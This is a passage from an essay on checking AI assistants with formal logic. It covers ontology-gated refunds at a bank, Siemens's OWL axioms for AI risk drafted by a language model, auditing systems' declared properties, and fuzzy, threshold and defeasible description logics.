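Laws were much harder to translate than the datasets. Saha and colleagues used 108 sections of Virginia's driving code. The sections averaged 273 words, compared with nine words per instruction in a dataset of robot instructions. The four initial candidate formulas agreed in meaning for 86.7% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the legal sections. NeuroSTAR eventually settled on a formula for 107 sections, though one of these formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, reviewers looked at one sequence of events that broke the formula and judged whether it also broke the law, which it did in 89 cases. A correct formula always passes this test, but a formula that omits much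 of the law can also pass.

The main obstacle was missing vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had drawn up a list of 352 basic propositions for the formulas to use, but many sections needed others. The section on aggressive driving describes speeding, following too closely, ignoring lane markings and other behaviour. NeuroSTAR reduced it to:

```
□¬ego_aggressive_driving
```

This means the car never drives aggressively, which is true to the law but hardly useful. The proposition has a name but no definition (Doyle and Patil would call it a fake primitive), so somebody has to apply the whole section without help from the logic. The formulas also often omitted distances and speeds because the list had no propositions for them.

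### Reducing the need for translation

*Position* (2026) is more favourable to systems that join a language model to a formal checker. It argues that the checker remains sound even if a language model does the translating, and that translation makes formal checking possible in more domains. Its evidence includes a system that solved 95.08% of the problems in miniF2F, a mathematics benchmark, and in which the proof checker Lean certified every accepted step.

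But the statements to be proved in miniF2F are already written in formal language. If the model makes a mistake in a proof, Lean rejects the proof. When a model also translates the bank's message, it writes the statement to be proved, and a mistake in the translation can lead to a valid proof of something the assistant never said.

The bank can avoid some of this by translating from logic into words instead. Once the reasoner has proved SmallRefund(r1), a fixed template can produce the sentence "This refund is within our limit of 100 euros." People still have to check that the template matches the axiom, but only once, before any customer sees its output. Templates work for standard notices but not for open conversation.

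An assistant's actions are easier to check than its sentences. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that a new AWS service blocks an agent's tool calls, the requests it sends to other software, when they violate company policy. If the bank's assistant requests a refund through a form with fields for the amount, customer and original charge, ordinary code can turn those fields into facts for the ontology. But the language model may still fill in some fields from the conversation. If Ana complains about a payment she doesn't recognise, the model must choose between "fraud", "duplicate charge" and "other", and a wrong choice can make a forbidden refund look permitted. The bank should therefore take the charge amount and the customer's status from its own records, and have an employee confirm the reason when the refund depends on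 it.

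## Auditing an AI system's declared properties: the Siemens risk ontology

A form with fixed fields can describe an AI system, just as it can describe a refund. Siemens assesses each of its AI projects with a questionnaire of 33 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system processes personal data. About 63 rules then determine which hazards deserve attention. Experts have applied these rules by hand, which is slow and can produce different results from one expert to another. *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning* (Goyal, Kamath and Sunder, 2026) turns the answers into an ABox and the rules into OWL 2 axioms, so that the HermiT reasoner can derive the hazards. A language model drafted the axioms, so the study also provides evidence on how well a language model can write an ontology.

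### From answers to hazards

The axioms take their vocabulary from two ontologies. One is the public AI Risk Ontology, which Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2022) introduced in *AIRO* to describe AI systems, the people they affect and the harm they may do. The other is GARM, an internal Siemens extension with 130 classes, including types of hazard, output and training technique.

The main example is an imaginary HR chatbot. It is fully autonomous, produces text, and uses a language model fine-tuned on employees' personal data. In the notation used for the bank, its ABox is:

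```
AISystem(chatbot)
hasModel(chatbot, model1)
AIModel(model1)
usesTechnique(model1, FineTuning)
producesOutput(chatbot, output1)
Text(output1)
hasAutomationLevel(chatbot, L5_Observer)
processesPersonalData(chatbot, true)
```

One Siemens rule concerns hallucination, which is when an AI model makes something up. The rule flags this hazard for any system that has an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video:

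```
AISystem ⊓ ∃hasModel.AIModel
         ⊓ ∃producesOutput.(Text ⊔ Audio ⊔ Image ⊔ Video)
    ⊑ ∃hasRelevantHazard.{Hallucination}
```

HermiT's conclusion about the chatbot follows in four steps.

1. The chatbot has a hasModel link to model1, which is an AI model, so it belongs to ∃hasModel.AIModel.
2. It produces output1, which is a text and so belongs to Text ⊔ Audio ⊔ Image ⊔ Video. The chatbot therefore meets the condition about outputs.
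3. It is also an AI system, so it meets all the conditions on the left of ⊑.
4. It must therefore have a hasRelevantHazard link to something in {Hallucination}. That class contains only the individual Hallucination, so hasRelevantHazard(chatbot, Hallucination) follows.

The "or" doesn't require the reasoner to check separate cases, because it is on the left of ⊑. The axiom is equivalent to four simpler ones, one for each type of output. HermiT took less than a second on each project.

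Goyal and colleagues don't claim that OWL is faster than an ordinary rule engine, which could apply the same rules. They chose it partly because its class hierarchy sorts the hazards into categories without further rules, and because other organisations can share the vocabulary. They also argue that Siemens can add new kinds of output without rewriting the existing rules, but this is true only if the new kind is a subclass of an existing one. If Siemens added "3D model" as a fifth type of output, the hallucination rule wouldn't cover it until somebody edited the axiom.

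AIRO is designed around the EU AI Act, which has four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists them as unacceptable (banned), high, limited, and minimal or none. AIRO helps a company work out whether its system is high-risk under Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The ontology's documentation, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, reduces that list to five questions about a system: its domain, its purpose, its capability, who deploys it and whom it affects. Certain combinations of answers make a system high-risk, such as those for software that sorts job applicants' CVs, though there are exceptions. The Siemens hazards are a separate classification, so a system can have many of them without being high-risk under the Act. The eight facts about the HR chatbot don't include its purpose, so they aren't enough to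 determine whether it is high-risk.

### Three ways to write the rule

The language model first proposed two other versions of the hallucination rule. If L stands for everything on the left of ⊑ in the axiom above, the three versions are:

```
A    HallucinationRiskProfile ≡ L
B    L ⊑ HallucinationHazard
C    L ⊑ ∃hasRelevantHazard.{Hallucination}
```

Version A defines a class of systems at risk of hallucination, and Goyal and colleagues consider the definition sound. But they also needed to link each system to a particular hazard, and the model gave that hazard the same name as the class, HallucinationRiskProfile. HermiT rejected the result as inconsistent.

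Version B classifies the chatbot as a hazard. People naturally say that a chatbot "is a hallucination risk", and the axiom encodes that sentence too literally. The chatbot belongs to L, so the reasoner infers that it is a HallucinationHazard. In AIRO, every hazard is a risk source and every risk source is a risk concept, so the chatbot becomes those too. A manager's search for all the hazards in the company's projects would return the HR chatbot.

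HermiT reported no contradiction, so the ontology can't have declared AI systems and hazards disjoint. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) explains that some pairs of classes in AIRO have no disjointness axioms because those classes can share members. That reason arguably applies here, since AIRO defines a hazard as a source of potential harm, and a dangerous AI system could be one. But Siemens could have declared AI systems disjoint from its own class of hallucination hazards, and HermiT would then have detected the mistake by itself.

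Version C links the chatbot to the hazard without changing the chatbot's classification. Goyal and colleagues tested all three versions on four kinds of rule, including rules with nested "or" conditions, and only C gave the right results for all four.

### Five kinds of error

The model that drafted the axioms was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. For each rule, it received the whole of GARM, the rule in English and one finished axiom as an example. HermiT then tested the new axiom, and the model received the results and tried again. Goyal and colleagues built their first prototype in hours instead of weeks, but every axiom needed at least one correction. They sorted the errors into five types:

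| Error | What the model did | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| E1: punning | gave a class and an individual the same name | HermiT rejected the ontology |
| E2: wrong identifier | wrote "garm#" for "garm" when importing GARM | the import failed in Protégé, an ontology editor |
| E3: subsumption pollution | made the chatbot a kind of hazard | HermiT's conclusions about a test case |
| E4: type too general | recorded an output only as a "modality" | an expected hazard didn't appear |
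| E5: one file for everything | put the classes, rules and project facts together | reasoning failed in the database |

The paper's summary describes four of the five as "detectable only by a formal reasoner", but its table lists only two, E1 and E3, as detected by HermiT. HermiT needed a test case to detect E3 because the ontology was consistent. The wrong identifier in E2 came from an inconsistency that the model copied from the source ontology. E5 isn't a logical mistake, since a reasoner on one computer merges all the files. It matters because the databases that store such ontologies apply OWL reasoning only to a designated part of the data.

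E4 is the most worrying error for an audit, because the result looks like good news. When the model wrote an ABox from a project's documentation, it classified outputs as Modality instead of Text or Audio. In the HR example, this would replace one fact:

```
Text(output1)    becomes    Modality(output1)
```

Text is only one kind of modality in the Siemens ontology. In some models of the changed knowledge base, output1 is a vibration or a flashing light, so step 2 of the derivation fails and the reasoner no longer infers the hallucination hazard. Under the open-world assumption, whether the chatbot has this hazard is undetermined, but a person who reads the list of hazards will assume that the chatbot doesn't have any that are missing from it.

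Siemens could state that every modality is text, audio, an image or video. The reasoner would then derive the hazard without knowing which of these output1 is, but the statement would be false for a system that controls a motor. A SHACL check that every output has a specific type would be safer, because it would report the incomplete record as an error.

The word "modality" also changes meaning. AIRO's documentation defines it as the form in which a system exists, and Golpayegani and colleagues give software and services as examples. Goyal and colleagues use it as the superclass of text and audio, which are forms of output. A reasoner can't detect the change because AIRO's definition is an English comment, not an axiom.

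### Did the model break OWL's rules?

Goyal and colleagues attribute HermiT's rejection of version A to punning, the use of one name for both a class and an individual. They say this violates OWL 2 DL. The 2004 version of OWL DL did forbid it, but OWL 2 allows it and treats the two uses as unrelated.

Punning can't cause a contradiction by itself. If HallucinationRiskProfile names both a class and an individual, an interpretation assigns a set to the class and an object to the individual, and the object doesn't have to belong to the set. So if an ontology has separate names for the class and the individual, any model of it is still a model after they are given the same name.

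Golpayegani and colleagues (2026) deliberately designed the concepts in VAIR, AIRO's companion vocabulary, to work as both classes and instances, and they checked AIRO and VAIR for consistency using reasoners including HermiT. The Siemens example also appears to contain punning. Goyal and colleagues list FineTuning and L5_Observer among GARM's classes, but their facts about the chatbot use both names for individuals, and HermiT accepted those facts.

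So something else probably caused the rejection, such as another axiom or the software that passes the ontology to HermiT. Version A could have worked with one more axiom:

```
HallucinationRiskProfile ⊑ ∃hasRelevantHazard.{Hallucination}
```

Together with the definition, this gives the chatbot the same link as version C. Version C is still a good choice because it is shorter. But if the diagnosis of E1 is wrong, some of the corrections may have fixed a problem that the language model didn't cause.

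The study is also a poor guide to how often a current model would make these errors. Goyal and colleagues tested one model, which was old by 2026, and don't report how many times each error occurred.

### What two test projects can show

Goyal and colleagues tested 50 axioms. About 13 of the 63 rules therefore had no axiom yet, so the hazards in those rules could not appear for any project. They tested the axioms on two projects, the imaginary HR chatbot and a real voice assistant. The voice assistant has three models, for language, speech recognition and speech production. It processes no personal data and has a low level of automation.

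| | HR chatbot | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards derived from all 50 axioms | 42 | 11 |
| Hazards derived from the 15 axioms compared with experts | 15 | 7 |
| Disagreements with the experts on those 15 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect agreement is limited evidence that the rules are accurate, because the chatbot triggers all 15 of the rules that the experts assessed. A program that flagged every hazard for every system would have got the same score on the chatbot. Only the voice assistant tests whether the rules avoid false positives, and it tests this for just eight rules.

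The other seven rules fire for both projects. One, about changes in the data a system encounters, is meant to apply to every AI system. The other six, including the hallucination rule, would have passed the test even if their axioms had lost all their conditions.

The test also can't distinguish "and" from "or" in some rules. One rule flags legal restrictions on automated decisions if a system processes personal data *and* is fully autonomous. The chatbot meets both conditions and the voice assistant meets neither, so the two results would be the same if the axiom used "or" by mistake. A third project that processes personal data but leaves decisions to people would reveal the error.

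Siemens could improve its testing with little effort by checking each axiom separately. The hallucination rule depends on five yes-or-no facts: whether the system has a model, and whether it produces each of four types of output. That gives 32 combinations. The rule should fire in the 15 that have a model and at least one type of output, but not in the other 17. A short program could check the reasoner's conclusion for all 32. It couldn't test all 33 answers together this way, because they have more than eight billion combinations.

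The paper reports no comparison with experts for the other 35 axioms, which produced 27 of the chatbot's hazards and four of the voice assistant's. If five of the 50 axioms were wrong, a random sample of 15 would miss all five about 15% of the time. Goyal and colleagues call their 15 representative but don't say they chose them at random.

The paper also states that each axiom in use has a formal proof of consistency, but the ontology would still have been consistent if the model had attached the hallucination conditions to the copyright infringement hazard.

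### Answers about a system that doesn't exist

The reasoner derived 42 hazards for an HR chatbot that nobody has built. It could do so because it needs only a description of the system. Each conclusion has the form:

```
rules, answers ⊨ hazard
```

The audit therefore shows that certain hazards follow if the answers are true and the rules are right. Goyal and colleagues point out that an auditor can trace every hazard back to an axiom and a recorded fact. But the trace ends at that fact, which may come from someone ticking a box.

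If the team answers that its chatbot processes no personal data, the hazards of personal data use and restricted automated decisions both disappear from the list. Then an employee asks the chatbot about sick leave and describes an illness. The team may have answered honestly, thinking only of stored data. The audit's list of hazards is still too short, although every step in the audit is valid.

Some answers depend as much on how the team describes a system as on how the system works. The reasoner applies the rule about information from providers of general-purpose AI models to the chatbot but not to the voice assistant. AIRO, following the AI Act, defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. Many large language models would fit this definition. One of the voice assistant's three models is a language model, but the paper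 describes all three as task-specific. The experts agreed with the reasoner's result for the voice assistant, but another team might have described the same model differently.

The hazards are also general. A hallucination flag means that the system has a model and produces some common type of output, so a chatbot that is rarely wrong gets the same flag as one that is often wrong.

Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis used AIRO to describe VioGén, a system the Spanish police use to estimate how likely it is that a victim of gender violence will be attacked again by the same person. Their description records the officers' power to raise the score as a human oversight measure. According to an outside audit, however, the officers mostly trusted the score even when there were warning signs. An ontology that recorded only their power to raise the score would have made the oversight look better than it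 was.

The other case is Uber's use of facial recognition to check drivers' identities. The AIRO description gives the system's expected accuracy as "high", but it also records that the system failed to identify some drivers from ethnic minorities, which could lead to unfair dismissal. Both entries can be true, since a system can have high average accuracy and still make frequent errors for a small group. A rule that used only the expected accuracy would not detect these failures.

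The EU's AI Act also starts from what a provider declares, defining a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider whose examples or marketing promote high-risk uses could not avoid high-risk status merely by excluding those uses in its terms of service. An auditor at Siemens could similarly compare a team's answers with the system's manual and advertising. This would expose some false answers, though these documents, like the answers, are only what people say about the system.

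### Connecting declarations to behaviour

To find out whether the answers are true, an auditor needs evidence from the running system. Different answers need different evidence:

| Declared property | Evidence an auditor could collect |
|---|---|
| The system uses a particular model | tests that identify the model behind the service |
| It processes no personal data | a search of stored conversations and of data sent to other software |
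| A person reviews each decision | how often reviewers change a decision, and how long they spend on it |
| It produces only text | the output formats that the surrounding software allows |

Researchers have made the most progress on identifying which model is running, though this doesn't reveal whether employees tell it about their illnesses. Companies often reach a model through a reseller, who can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint and compares the reseller's service with the official one. Across 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved money and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools models choose in set situations, and it distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested. However, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted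 LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on output or style are often unreliable against realistic substitutions.

An auditor can disprove a "no" answer about personal data with a single conversation but cannot prove it by sampling. If one conversation in 1,000 contains personal data, a random sample of 300 conversations would miss it about 74% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 would miss it about 5% of the time. The auditor also has to recognise personal data when it appears, which raises again the problem of translating conversation into facts.

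It matters how the auditor records such a finding. If processesPersonalData is functional, adding the value "true" to a declared "false" makes the knowledge base inconsistent, and it then entails every hazard for every system. If the property isn't functional, both values stand and the right hazards appear, but nobody learns that the team's answer was wrong. Two separate properties avoid both problems:

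```
∃declaresPersonalData.{false} ⊓ ∃observedPersonalData.{true}
    ⊑ MisdescribedSystem
```

The hazard rules can then use the observed value when there is one. IBM's *ai-risk-ontology* already has classes for questionnaires and for the results of evaluating a particular model, so one ontology can hold both kinds of information. However, a result for a model may not hold for a system built on it. A model may hallucinate less when the chatbot gives it the company's leave policy to read, and more after a team fine-tunes it on old emails. The auditor should therefore test the complete system, record its version, and repeat the test when the team changes the model or its instructions.

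The bank can get stronger evidence for some properties by enforcing them outside the assistant. If the bank declares that the assistant never issues a refund above 100 euros, and the payment system rejects any larger request, an auditor can inspect and test the payment system instead of sampling conversations. The auditor should also check whether the assistant can pay Ana her 250 euros as three smaller refunds.

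## What cannot be fully written down: vagueness, exceptions and change

An auditor can correct a false answer on a questionnaire by searching stored conversations, but some questions have no settled answer. Nobody may have decided whether a word covers the case at hand, or the word may apply only to some degree. A rule may have exceptions that nobody listed, and the business may have changed since somebody wrote the ontology. Each of these problems threatens the fifth premise, that the assistant's owners can specify in advance which actions are permitted.

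### A carer with the customer's card

Suppose Fay, an elderly customer, gives her bank card to her carer, Eli, and asks him to get an 80-euro charge refunded. Eli contacts the assistant and passes the identity check with answers that Fay supplied. It is unclear whether a verified customer requested this refund. Fay agreed to it, and the money will go into her account, but the bank runs the check to find out who is asking, and the person asking is Eli.

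The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this kind of gap "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be a case in which neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. In Waismann's 1945 example, chemists discover a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation, and the existing definition doesn't settle whether it is gold. Shapiro and Roberts add that such gaps often appear when an assumption behind a word fails. "Mother" was clear enough until one woman could supply the egg, another carry the foetus and a third bring up the child. The bank's staff similarly assumed that whoever passes the check owns the account.

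A reasoner's output doesn't show that Eli's case is unusual. If the ABox doesn't state whether Eli is a verified customer, the refund is undetermined, just as Bo's was. An abduction program would return VerifiedCustomer(eli) as the missing fact, and an employee would look for it. There was a record to find in Bo's case, but the employee may already know everything relevant about Eli and still have to decide whether Eli counts as verified. Description logic can't represent this difference, because in every interpretation each individual is either inside VerifiedCustomer or outside it.

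The best formal reply is to add vocabulary, as English speakers did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". The bank could create a class of authorised representatives, people an account holder has named in writing, and state which refunds they may request. That settles Eli's case, but not what to do if Fay was confused when she signed or named a company. Waismann thought definitions of such words always remain open to correction.

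The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. Harvard's *Legal Theory* quotes his 1958 discussion of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but roller skates and toy cars fall into a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart argues that we shouldn't even want a rule that settles every case. A definition that did this would fix some answers "in advance, but also in the dark", because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and their aims are partly unformed. For example, the council hasn't decided how much quiet it would give up for the sake of children's play until somebody turns up with an electric toy car.

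The bank also hasn't decided how much fraud it would risk to help people who depend on carers. If an ontologist writes that only account holders count as verified customers, the reasoner will exclude Eli even though nobody at the bank has considered the question.

Hart describes how a legislature can deal with this by setting a general standard, such as a "fair rate", and leaving an agency to work out the details after studying the industry. The bank could likewise define a class of requests that only an employee may decide. But someone or something has to put Eli's request into that class. Hart remarks that a rule cannot "step forward to claim its own instances", and the same is true of an axiom. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues against Waismann that definitions aren't the only way to draw a boundary, so the bank could also collect decided cases as examples. But a reasoner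 can't judge whether Eli resembles an earlier carer closely enough.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, went further. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller insisted that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. That seems too strong for the bank, which will receive thousands of plain cases like Ana's 80-euro refund every week. An ontology that handled only those correctly would still be worth having, as long as the unusual cases didn't pass through it unnoticed.

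### When an explanation becomes advice

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Gold", which has open texture, has a steady use today that only an imagined discovery puts in doubt, whereas the use of vague words such as "heap" and "pink" fluctuates. Waismann thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness. For example, Shapiro and Roberts suggest we could agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres.

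Suppose the bank lets its assistant explain interest rates, but still doesn't let it give investment advice. The assistant might send any of these messages:

1. Our savings account pays 2% a year.
2. Over the past twenty years, share funds have earned more than savings accounts.
3. Many customers with savings like yours keep part of them in our share fund.
4. You should move 5,000 euros into our share fund.

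Message 1 is an explanation and message 4 is advice. Employees will disagree about the other two, and someone could write a dozen more in between, each barely different from the next. An ordinary ontology requires a sharp line somewhere in that series.

Fuzzy description logics replace the line with degrees. In *Reasoning within Fuzzy Description Logics* (2011), a concept is a fuzzy set, which gives each thing a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Message 2 might be an explanation to degree 0.7 and advice to degree 0.3. The paper describes a degree of 0.8 as "likely" membership, which is misleading because a degree isn't a probability. An employee who has read message 2 knows exactly what it contains and is unsure only what to call it.

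Familiar axioms change their meaning in fuzzy logic. These two are equivalent in ordinary description logic:

```
RateExplanation ⊓ InvestmentAdvice ⊑ ⊥
RateExplanation ⊑ ¬InvestmentAdvice
```

Under the simplest fuzzy semantics, named after Lotfi Zadeh, the degree of C ⊓ D is the smaller of the two degrees, and the degree of ¬C is 1 minus the degree of C. The inclusion C ⊑ D holds if everything belongs to D to at least the degree that it belongs to C. For message 2, the first axiom requires 0.3 to be at most 0, which is false. The second requires 0.7 to be at most 1 − 0.3, which is true. So the first axiom forbids any mixture of explanation and advice, while the second allows mixtures whose degrees add up to no more than 1. A bank that converted its ontology to fuzzy logic would have to choose between these two forms for every disjointness axiom.

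The other difficulty is computation. *Reasoning in Infinitely Valued G-IALCQ* (Borgwardt and Peñaloza, 2015) reports that most fuzzy description logics with degrees from 0 to 1 become undecidable once they include negation and general inclusions. *Non-expansive Fuzzy ALC* (Gebhart, Schröder and Wild, 2025) describes a trade-off between two versions of fuzzy logic. The Zadeh version is easy to compute but behaves almost exactly like ordinary logic. A concept can reach a degree of 0.5 or more if and only if it is satisfiable in the two-valued sense. The Łukasiewicz version, which adds degrees together, has better logical properties but is undecidable with a general TBox.

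Gebhart and colleagues propose a compromise that lets modellers add or subtract a constant. The bank could then write:

```
Recommendation ⊖ 0.2 ⊑ InvestmentAdvice
```

A message that is a recommendation to degree 0.9 is therefore advice to at least degree 0.7. Reasoning in this language is ExpTime-complete, as it is in ordinary ALC.

However, the gate still has to either send message 2 or withhold it. If it withholds every message that counts as advice to degree 0.5 or more, there is a sharp line again, and somebody has to explain why one message scored 0.49 and another 0.51.

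Threshold concepts keep a sharp boundary between members and non-members but are meant to place it more sensibly. *Adding Threshold Concepts to the Description Logic EL* (Baader, Brewka and Fernández Gil, 2015) uses a function that computes the degree to which an individual belongs to a concept. A threshold concept then contains every individual whose degree is above or below a chosen value. In an example from *Decidability and Complexity of Threshold Description Logics Induced by Concept Similarity Measures* (Baader and Fernández Gil), the required degree is 0.8 or more.

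| | Fuzzy concept | Threshold concept |
|---|---|---|
| Does a message belong? | to some degree | yes or no |
| Source of the degree | each interpretation assigns one | a fixed function computes it |
| What the bank must choose | degrees for its facts, and a meaning for "and" | the definition, the function and the threshold |

According to *Extending the description logic EL with threshold concepts induced by concept measures*, threshold concepts suit domains where exact definitions are hard to find and ordinary ones may become very large. If advice had ten typical features and a message needed any six of them to count as advice, an ontologist using plain EL would have to write 210 inclusions, one for each set of six.

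A simple function for the bank could count five features of a message: whether it names a product, recommends an action, mentions the customer's circumstances, predicts a return, and states an amount. Message 4 has three of them, so its degree is 0.6. A customer who asks what the savings account will earn might get the harmless reply, "On your balance of 5,000 euros, our savings account will pay 100 euros this year." This reply has every feature except a recommendation, so its degree is 0.8. Any threshold that blocks the advice in message 4 would therefore also block this explanation.

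The bank could fix this example by giving recommendations more weight, then look for the next one that fails. It could also use two thresholds, sending low-scoring messages, blocking high-scoring ones and giving the rest to an employee. That is probably the best available design, because an error near either threshold is then less serious. Some messages would still fall just short of each threshold, like the hard braking in the driving test.

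### Exceptions to a strict axiom

Let VerifiedRefund be the class of small refunds that verified customers request. The bank's definition makes all of them permitted actions. Then the legal department points out that the assistant mustn't pay refunds into frozen accounts, and an ontologist adds an exception:

```
VerifiedRefund ⊑ PermittedAction
FrozenRefund   ⊑ VerifiedRefund
FrozenRefund   ⊑ ¬PermittedAction
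```

A FrozenRefund is a verified refund into a frozen account. The first two axioms imply that it is permitted and the third implies that it isn't, so no FrozenRefund can exist. The ontology remains consistent because it has models that contain no FrozenRefund. But when a customer with a frozen account asks for a refund of 80 euros and the software records the request as a FrozenRefund, the knowledge base becomes inconsistent and therefore entails that every action is permitted.

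*Theoretical Foundations of Defeasible Description Logics* (Meyer, Moodley and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. Students don't get tax invoices, employed students do, and employed students who are parents don't. Written as strict axioms, these statements imply that there are no employed students.

The ontologist could instead put the exception into the original axiom, so that a verified refund is permitted if its account isn't frozen. But under the open-world assumption, the reasoner must then prove that Ana's account isn't frozen before it can infer that her refund is permitted. The axiom would also need exceptions for refunds that a court has forbidden, accounts whose owners have died, and charges that another department has already refunded. Each exception adds another negative fact that the reasoner has to prove for every customer.

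McCarthy called this the qualification problem in *Circumscription*. To state when a rowboat can cross a river, we have to mention that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and anyone can still think of further requirements. McCarthy also imagines giving someone the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that holds two. The solver proposes using a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When told the intended solution, the solver objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

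McCarthy's remedy is to conjecture that the only things with some property are those that must have it, given the facts. The bank could state that a verified refund is permitted unless it is blocked, then assume that no refund is blocked unless the facts require it. Formally, a conclusion follows if it holds in every minimal model, meaning every model in which the class Blocked can't be made any smaller.

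A modeller must choose carefully what else may vary when comparing models. The reasoner can conclude that Ana's refund is permitted if PermittedAction may vary, but not if it has to stay the same. In that case, a model in which r1 is blocked and not permitted counts as minimal, because unblocking r1 would make it permitted and so change PermittedAction. Meyer and colleagues consider such decisions the main drawback of circumscription, because they strongly affect the conclusions and can easily produce strange ones. Circumscription also usually makes reasoning considerably harder.

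### Rules that usually hold

Meyer and colleagues use defeasible inclusions instead, which state that a C is usually a D. We can write this as C ⇝ D. Suppose a frozen account blocks a refund unless a court has ordered the bank to pay it:

```
Strict     FrozenRefund ⊑ VerifiedRefund
           CourtRefund  ⊑ FrozenRefund

Usual      (a) VerifiedRefund ⇝ PermittedAction
           (b) FrozenRefund   ⇝ ¬PermittedAction
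           (c) CourtRefund    ⇝ PermittedAction
```

An algorithm first ranks the usual rules:

1. It treats (a), (b) and (c) as strict. A verified refund is still possible, but a frozen one isn't, and nor is a court-ordered one. Rule (a) gets rank 0.
2. It sets (a) aside. A frozen refund is now possible, but a court-ordered one would still be both permitted and not permitted. Rule (b) gets rank 1.
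3. It sets (b) aside as well. A court-ordered refund is now possible, so (c) gets rank 2.

To answer a question about a class, the algorithm drops the lowest-ranked rules until the class can have members, then reasons with the rest. Verified refunds are usually permitted under (a). For frozen refunds it drops (a), and (b) blocks them. For court-ordered refunds it drops (b) too, and (c) permits them. In effect, the rule with the more specific premise has priority, as *A Rational Entailment for Expressive Description Logics via Description Logic Programs* (2021) puts it.

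This method, called rational closure, removes the contradiction with little extra computation. It needs only ordinary entailment tests, six to rank these three rules, and its worst-case complexity is the same as for reasoning in ALC.

The logical drawbacks are more serious. When the algorithm drops a rank, it drops every rule in it. In the standard example, which Meyer and colleagues use, birds usually fly and usually have wings, but penguins usually don't fly. Rational closure then can't conclude that penguins usually have wings. Similarly, if the bank adds that verified refunds usually need a receipt, the reasoner won't conclude that court-ordered refunds need one, even though a court order is a good reason to keep a receipt. Other methods, such as lexicographic closure, can correct this.

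Rational closure also has trouble with roles. Given that workers usually have bosses as superiors and bosses are usually responsible, it can't infer that workers usually have responsible superiors. The 2019 version also leaves out the ABox, although a gate has to check particular refunds. Meyer and colleagues say a companion paper adds it.

A more specific premise doesn't necessarily have greater legal authority. Suppose the bank adds a class of verified refunds to people under sanctions:

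```
SanctionedRefund ⊑ VerifiedRefund
SanctionedRefund ⇝ ¬PermittedAction
```

The new rule gets rank 1. Suppose a court then orders a refund to somebody under sanctions. The algorithm drops ranks 0 and 1, including the sanctions rule, and rule (c) permits the payment. It does so only because rule (c) is an exception to an exception and therefore has a higher rank. Whether a court order overrides sanctions is a question for lawyers. They could add a rule for this combination, which would then take priority, but they would have to think of it first, and ten kinds of exception already give 45 pairs to consider.

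A default also changes what happens when a record is missing. Until now, the gate refused when the bank's records had a gap. Rule (a) permits a refund unless the facts make it exceptional, so if a freeze arrives an hour late, the assistant pays the refund. McCarthy warned that circumscription works as a rule of inference in a puzzle but is only a rule of conjecture in life. The bank can withdraw a conjecture when the freeze arrives, but it may not be able to get the money back. It should therefore require proof that an account isn't frozen, and leave defaults for matters such as receipts.

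Methods of this kind can't supply an exception that isn't on the list. Hart's answer to sceptics was that a rule ending in "unless …" is still a rule. If we promise to visit a friend and then have to look after somebody who is dangerously ill, we have a good excuse for not visiting, and promises in general still bind us. His argument is a fair defence of an unfinished ontology as a statement of policy. But his example relies on a person to recognise an emergency that the rule doesn't list, which a reasoner can't do.

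### Products that the ontology can't mention

Suppose the bank launches a loyalty scheme, and Ana asks for 80 euros in exchange for her points. The ontology has no class for such an exchange. The taxi booking had its own name, but here the language model that fills in the form may well choose the nearest option and record a refund of 80 euros to a verified customer. The reasoner then proves that the refund is permitted, although nobody at the bank has decided whether the assistant may exchange points for cash.

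The reasoner can't detect the mistake. Suppose two situations differ only in whether a payment reverses a charge or buys back points. If the vocabulary has no term for that difference, both situations satisfy the same axioms, and the reasoner gives the same answers in both. It has no contradiction to report, and the records have no gap because every field on the form has an entry.

The formal response is to add the concept and publish a new version of the ontology:

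```
PointsExchange ⊑ ⊤
PointsExchange ⊓ Refund ⊑ ⊥
```

The first axiom is true of any class and only introduces the name. The second makes the new class disjoint from refunds. Because entailment is monotonic, neither axiom cancels any earlier conclusion, so Ana's old request remains a permitted refund until somebody corrects the record. If an employee adds that it was a points exchange without deleting the original entry, the knowledge base becomes inconsistent.

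An archive of numbered versions, each with the dates when it was in force, lets an auditor check an action against the rules that applied at the time. If the bank raises its limit from 100 to 150 euros in June, the auditor must check a payment of 120 euros from March against the March version, under which it was over the limit. The auditor can also compare two versions to see which actions became permitted.

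Both measures start only after somebody has noticed the new product, so the bank needs another way to detect it. The bank could require a review of the ontology before every product launch. It could also add an "other" option to the form and track how often the assistant uses it. A sudden increase would suggest that customers are asking for something new. This warning fails if the model keeps choosing "refund" for these requests, so an employee should also read a random sample of the requests it classified with confidence.

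### Smith's argument about proofs and the world

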